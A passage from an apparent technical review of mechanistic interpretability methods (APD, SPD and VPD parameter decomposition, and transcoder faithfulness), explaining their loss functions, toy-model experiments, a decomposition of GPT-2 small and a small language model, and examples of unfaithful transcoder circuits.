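3. Run the network with only the components that remain, and penalise any difference from the target model's output.
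4. Penalise the rank of those components, and any gap between the sum of all components and the target model's weights.

The estimate in the first step is the attribution

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d} \big( \nabla_\theta f_o(x) \cdot P_c \big)^2}$$

where $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs and $\nabla_\theta f_o$ is its rate of change with respect to every weight. The dot product approximates how much that output would change if a researcher removed the component. Measuring this directly would require a separate run for every possible combination of ablations.

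The second step, top-k selection, requires choosing $k$, the average number of active components per input. In one experiment, $k$ was 1.28 and each batch contained 2,048 inputs, so APD kept 2,621 component activations per batch. A complex input could use more of these than a simple one.

The loss as a whole is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\ f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big) + \alpha \sum_{c \text{ kept}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

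Here $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the components kept for $x$, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are singular values, which give a matrix's strength along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Gradient-based training can't minimise a count, so APD instead penalises each singular value raised to a power $p$, usually below 1. With $p = 0.9$, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix of the same overall size with a single nonzero singular value of 1.41 has a penalty of about 1.37.

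Memory was one obstacle to using APD on larger models. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and a bigger network probably has more mechanisms. In the worst case, memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, so a model with a million weights would require storing a trillion numbers.

APD was also sensitive to its settings, above all to $k$, whose correct value nobody knows in advance for a real model. In the toy experiment above, about one input feature was active per example on average. With $k = 1.28$, APD could usually select more components than it needed, and it spread some computations over several of them. With $k = 1$, it could select too few on some batches, and more components ended up performing two unrelated computations.

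Gradient attributions can also be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the whole score of 10. The first position gets an attention weight of 0.99995. This attention weight barely responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient implies that removing the component would lower it by about 0.0005, when removal would actually lower it to 0.5.

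Braun and colleagues had particular difficulty with a small network they wrote by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. Slight changes to the settings led to very different results, and they call the decomposition they show "cherry-picked". They concluded that APD was suitable only for toy models.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

With SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the requirement that the pieces add up to the weights but changed nearly everything else. They split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

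$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c^l\, (v_c^l)^\top$$

For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 entries, a subcomponent consists of two vectors with a total of 3,840 numbers, while an APD component would need about 2.4 million numbers for that matrix alone. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can represent mechanisms in superposition. Each subcomponent has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, so SPD needs no rank penalty. If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several matrices, researchers have to group its subcomponents afterwards.

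SPD also replaces top-k selection with causal importance, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and input. Researchers can ablate up to a fraction $1 - g$ of the subcomponent without changing the output. They can remove all of it when $g$ is 0, up to 5% when $g$ is 0.95, and none when $g$ is 1.

Measuring this exactly would be impractical, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it. In the toy experiments, each network's only input is the dot product of $v_c$ with the activation that enters the weight matrix.

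On each training step, SPD tests the predictions by drawing a random ablation mask for every subcomponent:

$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1)$$

Stochastic decomposition multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and runs the network with the resulting weights $W'(x) = \sum_c m_c(x)\, u_c v_c^\top$. If $g = 0.2$ and the random number is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1. An unimportant subcomponent can have any mask from 0 to 1, so the output has to stay the same whether it is absent, fully present or somewhere in between.

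The losses are

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_l \Big\| W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top \Big\|^2}_{\text{add up to the weights}} + \beta_1 \underbrace{D\big(f(x|W'),\, f(x|W)\big)}_{\text{match under random masks}} + \beta_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{one layer}} + \beta_3 \underbrace{\sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p}_{\text{few are important}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{one layer}}$ repeats the test under random masks with only one layer masked at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The two kinds of pressure on causal importance have to balance. Without the last term, the predictors could set every $g$ to 1 and match the target model perfectly. Without the tests under random masks, they could set every $g$ to 0.

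The two-by-two matrix $W$ from the background on rank-one matrices shows how SPD chooses between different splits. One of them was

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

Suppose every input is a multiple of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. On $(1, -1)$, piece $A$ contributes nothing, so its mask makes no difference and its importance can fall to 0. $B$ produces the whole of the correct output, $(1, -1)$. If the predictor gave $B$ an importance of 0.4, its mask would average 0.7 and the output would average $(0.7, -0.7)$. Training would correct this by raising the importance towards 1. On $(1, 1)$, $A$ matters and $B$ does not, so the total importance is 1 on every input. If SPD had instead split $W$ into its two columns, both pieces would matter on every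 input and the total would be 2, so the last loss is lower for $A$ and $B$.

Bushnaq and colleagues give several reasons why SPD is easier to train than APD. The penalty $\beta_3$ has to be tuned to the model, but training is much less sensitive to it than to $k$. In SPD, almost every subcomponent also receives a training signal on every input. In APD only the selected components did, so a component that the attributions had wrongly left out could not improve. Finally, APD's rank penalty made components smaller than they should be, which conflicted with the requirement that they add up to the weights. SPD avoids this conflict by penalising causal importance instead of subcomponent size.

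Training with random masks may never include a rare combination of masked subcomponents that would change the output. A model can have thousands of unimportant subcomponents, and a random draw leaves them at about half strength on average, with many of the resulting errors cancelling out. The 2026 successor, VPD, therefore deliberately searches for harmful masks.

### Experiments with known answers

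Both teams tested their methods on networks small enough for them to know, or at least to have good reason to expect, what the correct decomposition was:

| Target model | Size | Expected pieces | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | Correct directions, but about 11% too short | Correct, with lengths within 1% |
| Superposition, larger | 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | Correct directions, but 6–7% too short | Correct, with lengths within 1% |
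| Superposition with an added identity matrix | The two sizes above | 5 + 2 and 40 + 10 | Failed | Correct |
| Compressed computation | 100 functions, 50 neurons | 100 in the input matrix | Mostly one per function, with some mixing | 100 in the input matrix |
| The same task over two layers | 100 functions, 25 neurons per layer | 100 across both layers | More mixing | 100, depending on the random seed |
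| The same task over three layers | 102 functions, 17 neurons per layer | 102 across all three layers | Struggled, because of its sensitivity to settings | 102, depending on the random seed |

The first two models are the networks from Elhage and colleagues that compress features and then reconstruct them. Each column of the weight matrix stores one feature. When only one feature is active, the network needs only its column, so the columns are the natural mechanisms. Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition can't find them, because they return at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the smaller model. Five came to match the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero.

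In the third model, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the compression and the reconstruction. A rank-two identity matrix needs at least two rank-one pieces, and SPD found exactly two, although it had more available. They included this case because a transcoder given more latents could keep dividing such a layer into narrower latents (feature splitting). Extra subcomponents bring no benefit in SPD because all the subcomponents must add up to the original matrix.

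The compressed-computation model is harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues trained it to turn each of 100 inputs $x_i$ into $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ with only 50 neurons. Many neurons contribute to each output, and each neuron contributes to many outputs. APD still found components that mostly matched one function each.

Braun and colleagues checked the components by deleting half of them at random. The error stayed fairly low when they spared the components responsible for the active inputs, but rose sharply when they deleted those as well. Some runs that spared the right components still had large errors, because a few components also computed part of a second function.

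The two methods decompose this model's output matrix, which carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream, differently. APD divided it into about 100 pieces, one per function. SPD found a single block of rank 50 that is active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right because it reconstructs the target's computation more cleanly, and that APD's result came from a poorly chosen $k$.

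They also admit that they didn't know which answer to expect. When they set SPD's penalty $\beta_3$ too high, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, though with poor reconstruction. So for this matrix, the experiment compares two methods without an independent answer to check them against.

Jai Bhagat and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on APD, later re-analyzed the model and raised doubts about the model itself in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The model stores its 100 inputs as random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. These directions are nearly at right angles, but two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. The training objective therefore includes an unintended second task, compensating for this mixing.

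Bhagat and colleagues separated the two tasks. The model performed better than a network that computes only 50 of the functions, but this advantage grew with the strength of the mixing and disappeared without it, so the model had probably not learned to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

This removes much of the evidence that parameter decomposition can disentangle computation in superposition. The components still match how the trained network uses its neurons, whatever the reason it learned those weights. But researchers assumed the correct answer was 100 separate functions, and finding 100 components is weaker evidence for a method if the network isn't computing 100 functions. The models that spread the task over several layers have the same design, so the same doubt probably applies to them. The superposition models remain the better test because their mechanisms are clear from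 the weights.

Each SPD subcomponent lies within a single matrix, so SPD can't on its own find a mechanism that spans layers. In their results over several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the subcomponents using their prior knowledge of the mechanisms, and they note that other models will need a clustering algorithm. They also suspect that predicting a subcomponent's importance from one layer's activations may be too limited, because its importance can depend on later layers.

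### First steps with transformers

None of these toy models processes a sequence of tokens. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to models that do. A predictor that looks at one position at a time may assign the same causal importance to both occurrences of "bank" in their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", although the second probably matters more for what follows. They therefore added a small attention network that lets the predictor take other positions into account. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from about ten steps per second to six.

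The toy task tests for an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. In each 64-token sequence, a special marker token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. A transformer with two attention layers and one head in each can solve this in two steps. In the first layer, the position after the first marker attends to the marker and records that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that position and copies its token.

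SPD recovered this circuit using one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. It used 11 in the second value matrix, of which about five were active at a time. Christensen and Smith attribute this to that matrix having to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

In the first step, the key matrix appears to match each token with the position after it. Removing the position information from the query reduced the attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09.

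With all the unimportant subcomponents removed, the decomposed model gave almost the same predictions as the original, but the attention pattern in its first layer was noticeably different (KL divergence of 0.385). This difference may have barely changed the predictions because most positions in that layer don't affect the answer.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small, using only two sentences as data: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of each correctly. They found 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods".

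Removing the corresponding directions from the original model's weights sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport. The edits had much less effect on 100 sentences about other facts. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edits had affected only the link from the athlete to the sport.

Earlier research had suggested that models store such facts closer to their middle layers. Christensen and Smith tested this on the Kobe Bryant sentence by deleting the whole MLP layer in which the fact is easiest to edit. They conclude that the fact isn't stored there, and that being able to edit a fact in a layer is poor evidence that the model stores it there.

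With so little data, SPD can find solutions unrelated to the original mechanism. Two sentences need only a small part of GPT-2, so training can build a shortcut in the unused part, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly. Other subcomponents can cancel the shortcut in the sum, so that all the subcomponents still add up to the original weights. Christensen and Smith often saw this happen and countered it by replacing only a random subset of layers in some of the tests, so that a shortcut couldn't rely on the rest of the decomposed network.

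The edits show that these subcomponents affect the two facts, but not how specific the subcomponents are. The subcomponent for "Woods" only had to distinguish one sentence from another, and a direction that affected facts about many golfers could also leave facts about the Eiffel Tower unchanged. Testing the edits on facts about other golfers would help settle this.

The count of 96 also understates how much of the model is in use. If a head's query and key matrices have no active subcomponents, the head still runs and attends equally to every position available to it. For this reason, Christensen and Smith don't compare the size of their result with that of other methods. They also point out that the correct decomposition is hard to establish even for small transformers, so their evidence comes largely from ablations.

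## Decomposing a whole language model with adversarial ablations

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to only part of GPT-2 small, using two sentences of data. With VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole small language model, using the same broad collection of text it was trained on. VPD keeps SPD's central requirement that the output stay unchanged when the unimportant parts are removed in any combination, fully or partially. It enforces this more strictly by searching for the combinations that change the output most.

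### Why any combination?

A weaker rule would require only that the output stay the same when researchers remove all the unimportant parts together. Bushnaq and colleagues construct a decomposition that would satisfy this weaker rule and explain nothing. For every text $x$ in the training data, they make up a component $\theta_x$ that gives the same output as the target model on that text, so that $f(x|\theta_x) = f(x|\theta)$. It has an importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on every other. One more component makes the sum correct:

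$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x$$

This last component has an importance of 0 everywhere. The components now add up to the target model's weights, only one is important on any given text, and that one reproduces the output perfectly. But the decomposition is just a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could build it without looking inside the target model, and it would predict nothing about new texts.

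The any-combination rule excludes the lookup table because its components interfere with each other. If $\theta_x$ works for a text about biology, adding an unrelated component made for a text about cooking will usually ruin the output. Goodfire stresses that a part is unimportant only if researchers can either remove it or leave it in without ruining the output.

The rule also affects components that cancel each other out. Suppose one component raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could be considered unimportant under the weaker rule. But removing only one changes the score, so both are important under VPD's rule.

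If the rule holds, researchers can combine explanations of different texts. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ are sufficient for one text and those in $S_2$ are sufficient for another. Then $S_1 \cup S_2$ should be sufficient for both, since the components added to each set make no difference to that set's text. A researcher could start by explaining single predictions, combine those explanations into an account of how the model closes brackets, and continue to broader behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

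### A false decomposition of the identity

The same problem can arise with a single small matrix. Suppose a layer passes a two-dimensional input on unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity $I$. Take eight directions $u_0, \dots, u_7$ in the plane, each of length one and 22.5 degrees from the next. The projection $P_k = u_k u_k^\top$ keeps the part of an input that lies along $u_k$ and discards the rest. The eight projections add up to $4I$, so a remainder of $-3I$ makes the total correct:

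$$P_0 + P_1 + \dots + P_7 - 3I = 4I - 3I = I$$

Suppose every input lies along one of the eight directions. For an input along $u_0$, the projection $P_0$ gives the right output by itself, so a predictor could give $P_0$ an importance of 1 and everything else 0. The correct decomposition consists of two perpendicular projections, and most of these inputs need both. A method that only counted important pieces would therefore rank the false decomposition higher.

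The table shows what happens to an input along $u_0$ when $P_0$ stays in place and the masks on the unimportant pieces vary:

| The other seven projections | The remainder | Output along the input, relative to the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 1 |
| Random masks | Random mask | 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.96 |
| Removed | Kept | −2 |
| Kept | Removed | 4 |

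At full strength, the seven projections together add 3 times the input, and the remainder subtracts the same amount. Random masks leave each piece at an average of half strength, so these effects cancel on average. $P_k$ contributes $\cos^2(22.5^\circ \times k)$ along the input. The squares of the seven contributions sum to 2, and the square of the remainder's contribution is 9. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of $1/12$, so the variance of the output is $(2+9)/12 \approx 0.92$, and the standard deviation is about 0.96.

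Combining explanations also fails here. $P_0$ is sufficient for inputs along $u_0$, and $P_1$ is sufficient for inputs along $u_1$. But with both in place, the output for an input along $u_0$ is about 1.85 times too large along $u_0$ and has an error of 0.35 perpendicular to it.

Random masks are enough to expose this decomposition because the error is almost as large as the output. This fits SPD's correct result on the toy model with an added identity matrix. In a forum discussion of SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues explained that the method leaves a matrix as a single transformation if the network uses it that way, and usually divides it further if a nonlinearity follows.

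Random masks are much worse at detecting many small errors. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each change a token's score by 0.01, half upward and half downward. Under random masks, their total effect has a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Removing just the ones that lower the score would raise it by 5, but a random draw has practically no chance of producing that combination.

Bushnaq and colleagues had such failures when they tried to decompose language models with random masks alone. They could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random, even though the masks affected only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They later repeated their main VPD run without the adversary, and the resulting decomposition performed especially badly when they removed most of each unimportant subcomponent. Random masks rarely test this case when there are thousands of subcomponents.

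### The five losses

Like SPD, VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. It also defines a remainder for each matrix, which contains whatever the subcomponents fail to add up to:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_{c} u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top$$

The remainder makes the sum exact. Its causal importance is 0 by definition, so it must make no difference whether the remainder is present.

A single transformer, much larger than the target model, predicts the causal importance $g$ of every subcomponent at every token position. It takes the target's activations from all layers and positions as input, whereas each of SPD's predictors took only a single number.

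Bushnaq and colleagues also corrected a flaw in how SPD computed importance, which had allowed masks to become slightly negative. When the penalty was too high, SPD had split the output matrix of the compressed-computation model into about one piece per function. The flaw turned out to be the main cause of this splitting, which largely disappeared after the correction.

The ablation masks have the same form as in SPD, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$ with $r$ between 0 and 1, but VPD chooses some values of $r$ at random and others adversarially. Every token position has its own masks, so the model runs with different weights $W'(r)$ at different positions. Training minimises

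$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rem}}$$

The coefficients differ so much because the losses have very different scales. The remainder penalty, for example, was 0.0000024 at the end of training.

**Adversarial reconstruction.** For a batch of $B$ texts, this loss is the largest divergence from the target model's predictions that the adversary can produce:

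$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b|W),\ f(x_b|W'(r))\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The adversary is an optimiser that repeatedly changes $r$ in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping each value between 0 and 1. It can't weaken a subcomponent whose importance is 1. Meanwhile, the main optimiser changes the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce the divergence.

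The **stochastic reconstruction** loss, carried over from SPD, uses the same formula, but without the maximum and with $r \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$. It keeps training from stalling early, and from improving the worst case by making the average too much worse. SPD also tested one layer at a time, which required a separate run of the model for each matrix. VPD instead masks a random selection of matrices, from one to all of them, so one run can test many arrangements.

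**Importance minimality.** With $T$ token positions in each text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c} |g_{b,t,c}^l|^p$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.1 is 0.01 when $p = 2$ and about 0.40 when $p = 0.4$. Optimisation is easier with a large $p$, while a small $p$ pushes small importances more strongly to zero. The coefficient of this loss is one of the hardest settings to choose. If it is too high, reconstruction gets worse, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once.

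**Frequency minimality.** A single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated circuits. Suppose one circuit reads direction $v_A$, the other reads $v_B$, and both write $u$. Their sum also has rank one:

$$u\,v_A^\top + u\,v_B^\top = u\,(v_A + v_B)^\top$$

If the two circuits are never necessary at the same position, one merged subcomponent is important exactly as often as the two separate ones combined. Importance minimality therefore does not favor separating them in VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in one computation when the dot product with their read direction was strongly positive, and in an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

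The frequency loss penalises subcomponents that are important too often:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l \log_2(1 + s_c^l), \qquad s_c^l = \sum_{b,t} |g_{b,t,c}^l|^p$$

$s_c^l$ is roughly the number of positions in the batch where the subcomponent matters. If each circuit matters at 50 positions, the merged subcomponent contributes $100 \log_2 101 \approx 666$ to the sum, while two separate subcomponents together contribute $2 \times 50 \log_2 51 \approx 567$.

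Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision needed to specify a subcomponent. A small error in a subcomponent's numbers does damage at every position where that subcomponent matters, so one that matters more often needs more bits. They also say they found the formula largely by experiment and aren't confident it is the best choice.

On its own, the frequency loss would also reward dividing a general mechanism into many narrow pieces, like the eight projections above. The reconstruction losses counteract this, because such pieces change the output on inputs where they are supposed to be unimportant. Splitting one necessary subcomponent into two smaller copies doesn't help either, because both copies would still be necessary and the total importance would rise, as Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out for SPD.

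**The remainder penalty.** This is the average squared size of the entries in the remainders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rem}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j} \big(\Delta_{ij}^l\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of weights VPD decomposes. A remainder can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation that the reconstruction losses fail to detect. In the identity example, the remainder $-3I$ would have a penalty of $(9 + 9)/4 = 4.5$. But this loss wouldn't exclude the lookup table, which can include $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ as an ordinary component and leave the official remainder at zero. Only the tests with different combinations of components exclude it.

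### An adversary that persists between batches

An adversary that could choose the worst masks for each text separately would be too strict. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, unused circuits still add a little noise to the output, but the noise is harmless as long as it mostly cancels out. The 1,000 small effects in the earlier example could be noise of this kind. If the adversary could always remove the effects that lower a score, VPD would have to treat many unused circuits as important.

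Noise varies from text to text, so masks that exploit it on one text should do little damage on another. A bad decomposition fails more consistently. With the eight projections, for instance, removing the remainder makes the output four times too large for every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that consistent failures matter more in practice. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by deleting the relevant subcomponents. The deletion applies one fixed mask to every text, and the model should behave as before on texts unrelated to biology. The fixed mask is unlikely to match the noise on any particular text, and even if it did, the edit would fail only on that text.

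Ideally, the adversary would use the same values of $r$ on the whole dataset, but optimising them would take too much compute. VPD approximates this by keeping the adversary's values from one batch to the next. Each batch has 64 places for texts, and the adversary has a separate value of $r$ for every subcomponent at every position in each place. The values stay with their place when a new text fills it, and the adversary updates them three times per training step. Because the texts keep changing, the adversary can make lasting progress only by exploiting weaknesses that affect many of them.

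The main optimiser could push this persistent adversary into a state where it no longer finds serious errors that still exist. To evaluate the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new adversary on each batch, make it use the same values on all the texts, and allow it more steps than in training. The KL divergence was 0.93 under this test, compared with 0.57 for the persistent adversary at the end of training and 0.24 for random masks. Adversaries with many more steps can still break the decomposition.

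### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism can consist of several subcomponents, such as the two perpendicular projections that make up an identity matrix. VPD groups subcomponents after training with a clustering algorithm based on the description length that Braun and colleagues proposed for APD. Each subcomponent starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random with a strong preference for merges that shorten the description most. Once only one group is left, it returns to the point where merging stopped making the description shorter. The algorithm only considers which subcomponents are important at the same token position, so it may miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key subcomponents of an induction head. Grouping only after training also makes the adversary stricter than necessary, because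 it can ablate half of a mechanism that researchers would later treat as one unit. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune the clustering carefully and rarely used it, since most individual subcomponents were already interpretable.

### The decomposed model

The target model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained on part of the Pile. They decomposed four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two MLP matrices in each layer. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the parameters. The decomposition leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end.

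VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still "alive" after training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million:

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive after training | Active per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

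A subcomponent is active here if its importance is above 0. On average, 205 are active, which is about 2% of those alive, or between eight and nine per matrix.

The 24 matrices could have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so 9,972 rank-one pieces can't add up to them unless the matrices' actual rank is much lower. If it isn't, the rest of the weights must be in the dead subcomponents and the remainders, which the decomposition treats as irrelevant to ordinary text. Those parts could still matter on unusual inputs, since VPD learns what is important from its training data.

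When Bushnaq and colleagues presented the work on a forum, one commenter worried that the method relies on each mechanism being important for only a few tokens, while the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those for deception, might be active much more often. The reply was that VPD can find mechanisms that are active almost everywhere. It found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together make attention focus on the previous token, and both are important at nearly every position. But if many circuits in a layer were necessary at every position, VPD would struggle to tell them apart. With the identity matrix, for example, if every input needs both projections, any other perpendicular pair would work equally well.

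To see how much of the target model's ability the decomposition preserves, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with several kinds of masks and measured the cross-entropy loss on text it hadn't trained on. All the rows below the target model leave out the remainders:

| Masks | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
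| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages compare each result with the target model at an earlier point in its training. With random masks, for example, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the target did after 26.9% of its training. A small increase in loss lowers the percentage sharply because a language model improves rapidly at first and then slowly. The last 18% of training reduced the target's loss by only about 0.01.

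The damage seems smaller when measured by the loss itself. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, so the model gives the correct next token about 21% less probability on average (geometric mean). The 205 active subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's predictive ability but lose most of what it gained in the later part of training.

Few papers on other methods report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one result for an SAE with 16 million latents, which recovered 10% of the pretraining compute when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD decomposes every layer and recovers 8% to 27%, depending on the ablations used. But the target models differ greatly in size, and the comparison assumes that their training was about equally compute-efficient.

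VPD could do better on some rows of the table if it were trained directly on the masks that keep only the important subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this gives almost perfect reconstruction, but they left those masks out of the training loss because a decomposition can do well on them without capturing how the target model works. The lookup table, for example, would score 100% on its training texts.

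## Which explanation matches the computation the network performs?

The lookup table is an extreme case, but either method can produce an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs by steps the network doesn't take. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting. Many procedures put a list in order, and the sorted list doesn't reveal which one was used. A researcher who has the wrong steps may predict a network's behaviour correctly on ordinary text but wrongly on an unusual prompt or after an edit to the weights.

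### The argument from architecture

The main objection of Bushnaq and colleagues is that a transcoder can carry out computations that the MLP layer it replaces couldn't carry out with any weights, because the transcoder is much wider and often uses a different nonlinear function. The CLT that Goodfire trained on GPT-2 small, for example, has 49,152 latents per layer, 16 for each of the layer's neurons. To trust such a substitute, researchers would need a fairly clear idea of the form of the target's computation before choosing the substitute's design and settings, but they are training the substitute to find that out.

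Parameter decomposition stays within the original architecture, because any combination of subcomponents, at any strength, adds up to weights that the target model could have had. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights.

This argument shows only that a transcoder can go wrong in more ways. Extra width isn't a fault in itself. If the target holds more circuits than neurons in superposition, a faithful account needs more parts than neurons, and VPD also allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns. Olah points out that a transcoder also has to match the target's true activations after every layer, using a single nonlinear step each time, which limits how far its computation can differ from the target's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the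 same program. The limit is looser for a CLT, because its early latents can supply part of the output of much later layers.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah built a toy example in which a transcoder goes wrong despite this limit. The target network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two ReLU neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, its latents matched these neurons almost exactly. He then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that recognises $p$ and writes $p$:

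$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Three ordinary latents could have handled $p$, but the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent activates instead of three. The latents for the first three inputs also changed so that they no longer activated on $p$. The target doesn't treat $p$ differently from any other input, so the transcoder had memorised an input that the target had not. Olah found that this memorisation became more likely with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty.

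The reconstruction error can't reveal the problem, because the output on $p$ is correct. The Jacobian can. This is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorising latent gives the correct output on $p$, but the Jacobians for the first three inputs are completely different:

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

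In the target, a small increase in the first input raises only the first output. With the memorising latent, it raises all three.

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Calculating them in full would be extremely expensive, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \big\| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \big\|^2$$

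In the toy example this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three inputs involved remained slightly off.

A transcoder can partly pass this test without matching the network's computation. Latents with large weights and strongly negative biases have large gradients but are barely active, so they can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match would be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain one large effect for that feature and about nine small ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that copied the small effects would be modelling interference. Olah presents all of this as preliminary, and the experiments cover only a one-layer network with a known answer.

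### Skipping a step

CLTs can also misrepresent a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes an example in a toy Boolean network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. Only four of the 16 possible inputs make the whole expression true. The CLT learned a first-layer latent for each of those four that wrote the final answer directly, so it used no second-layer latents. Its outputs were correct, but anyone reading its graph would conclude that the second layer does nothing with the results of the first.

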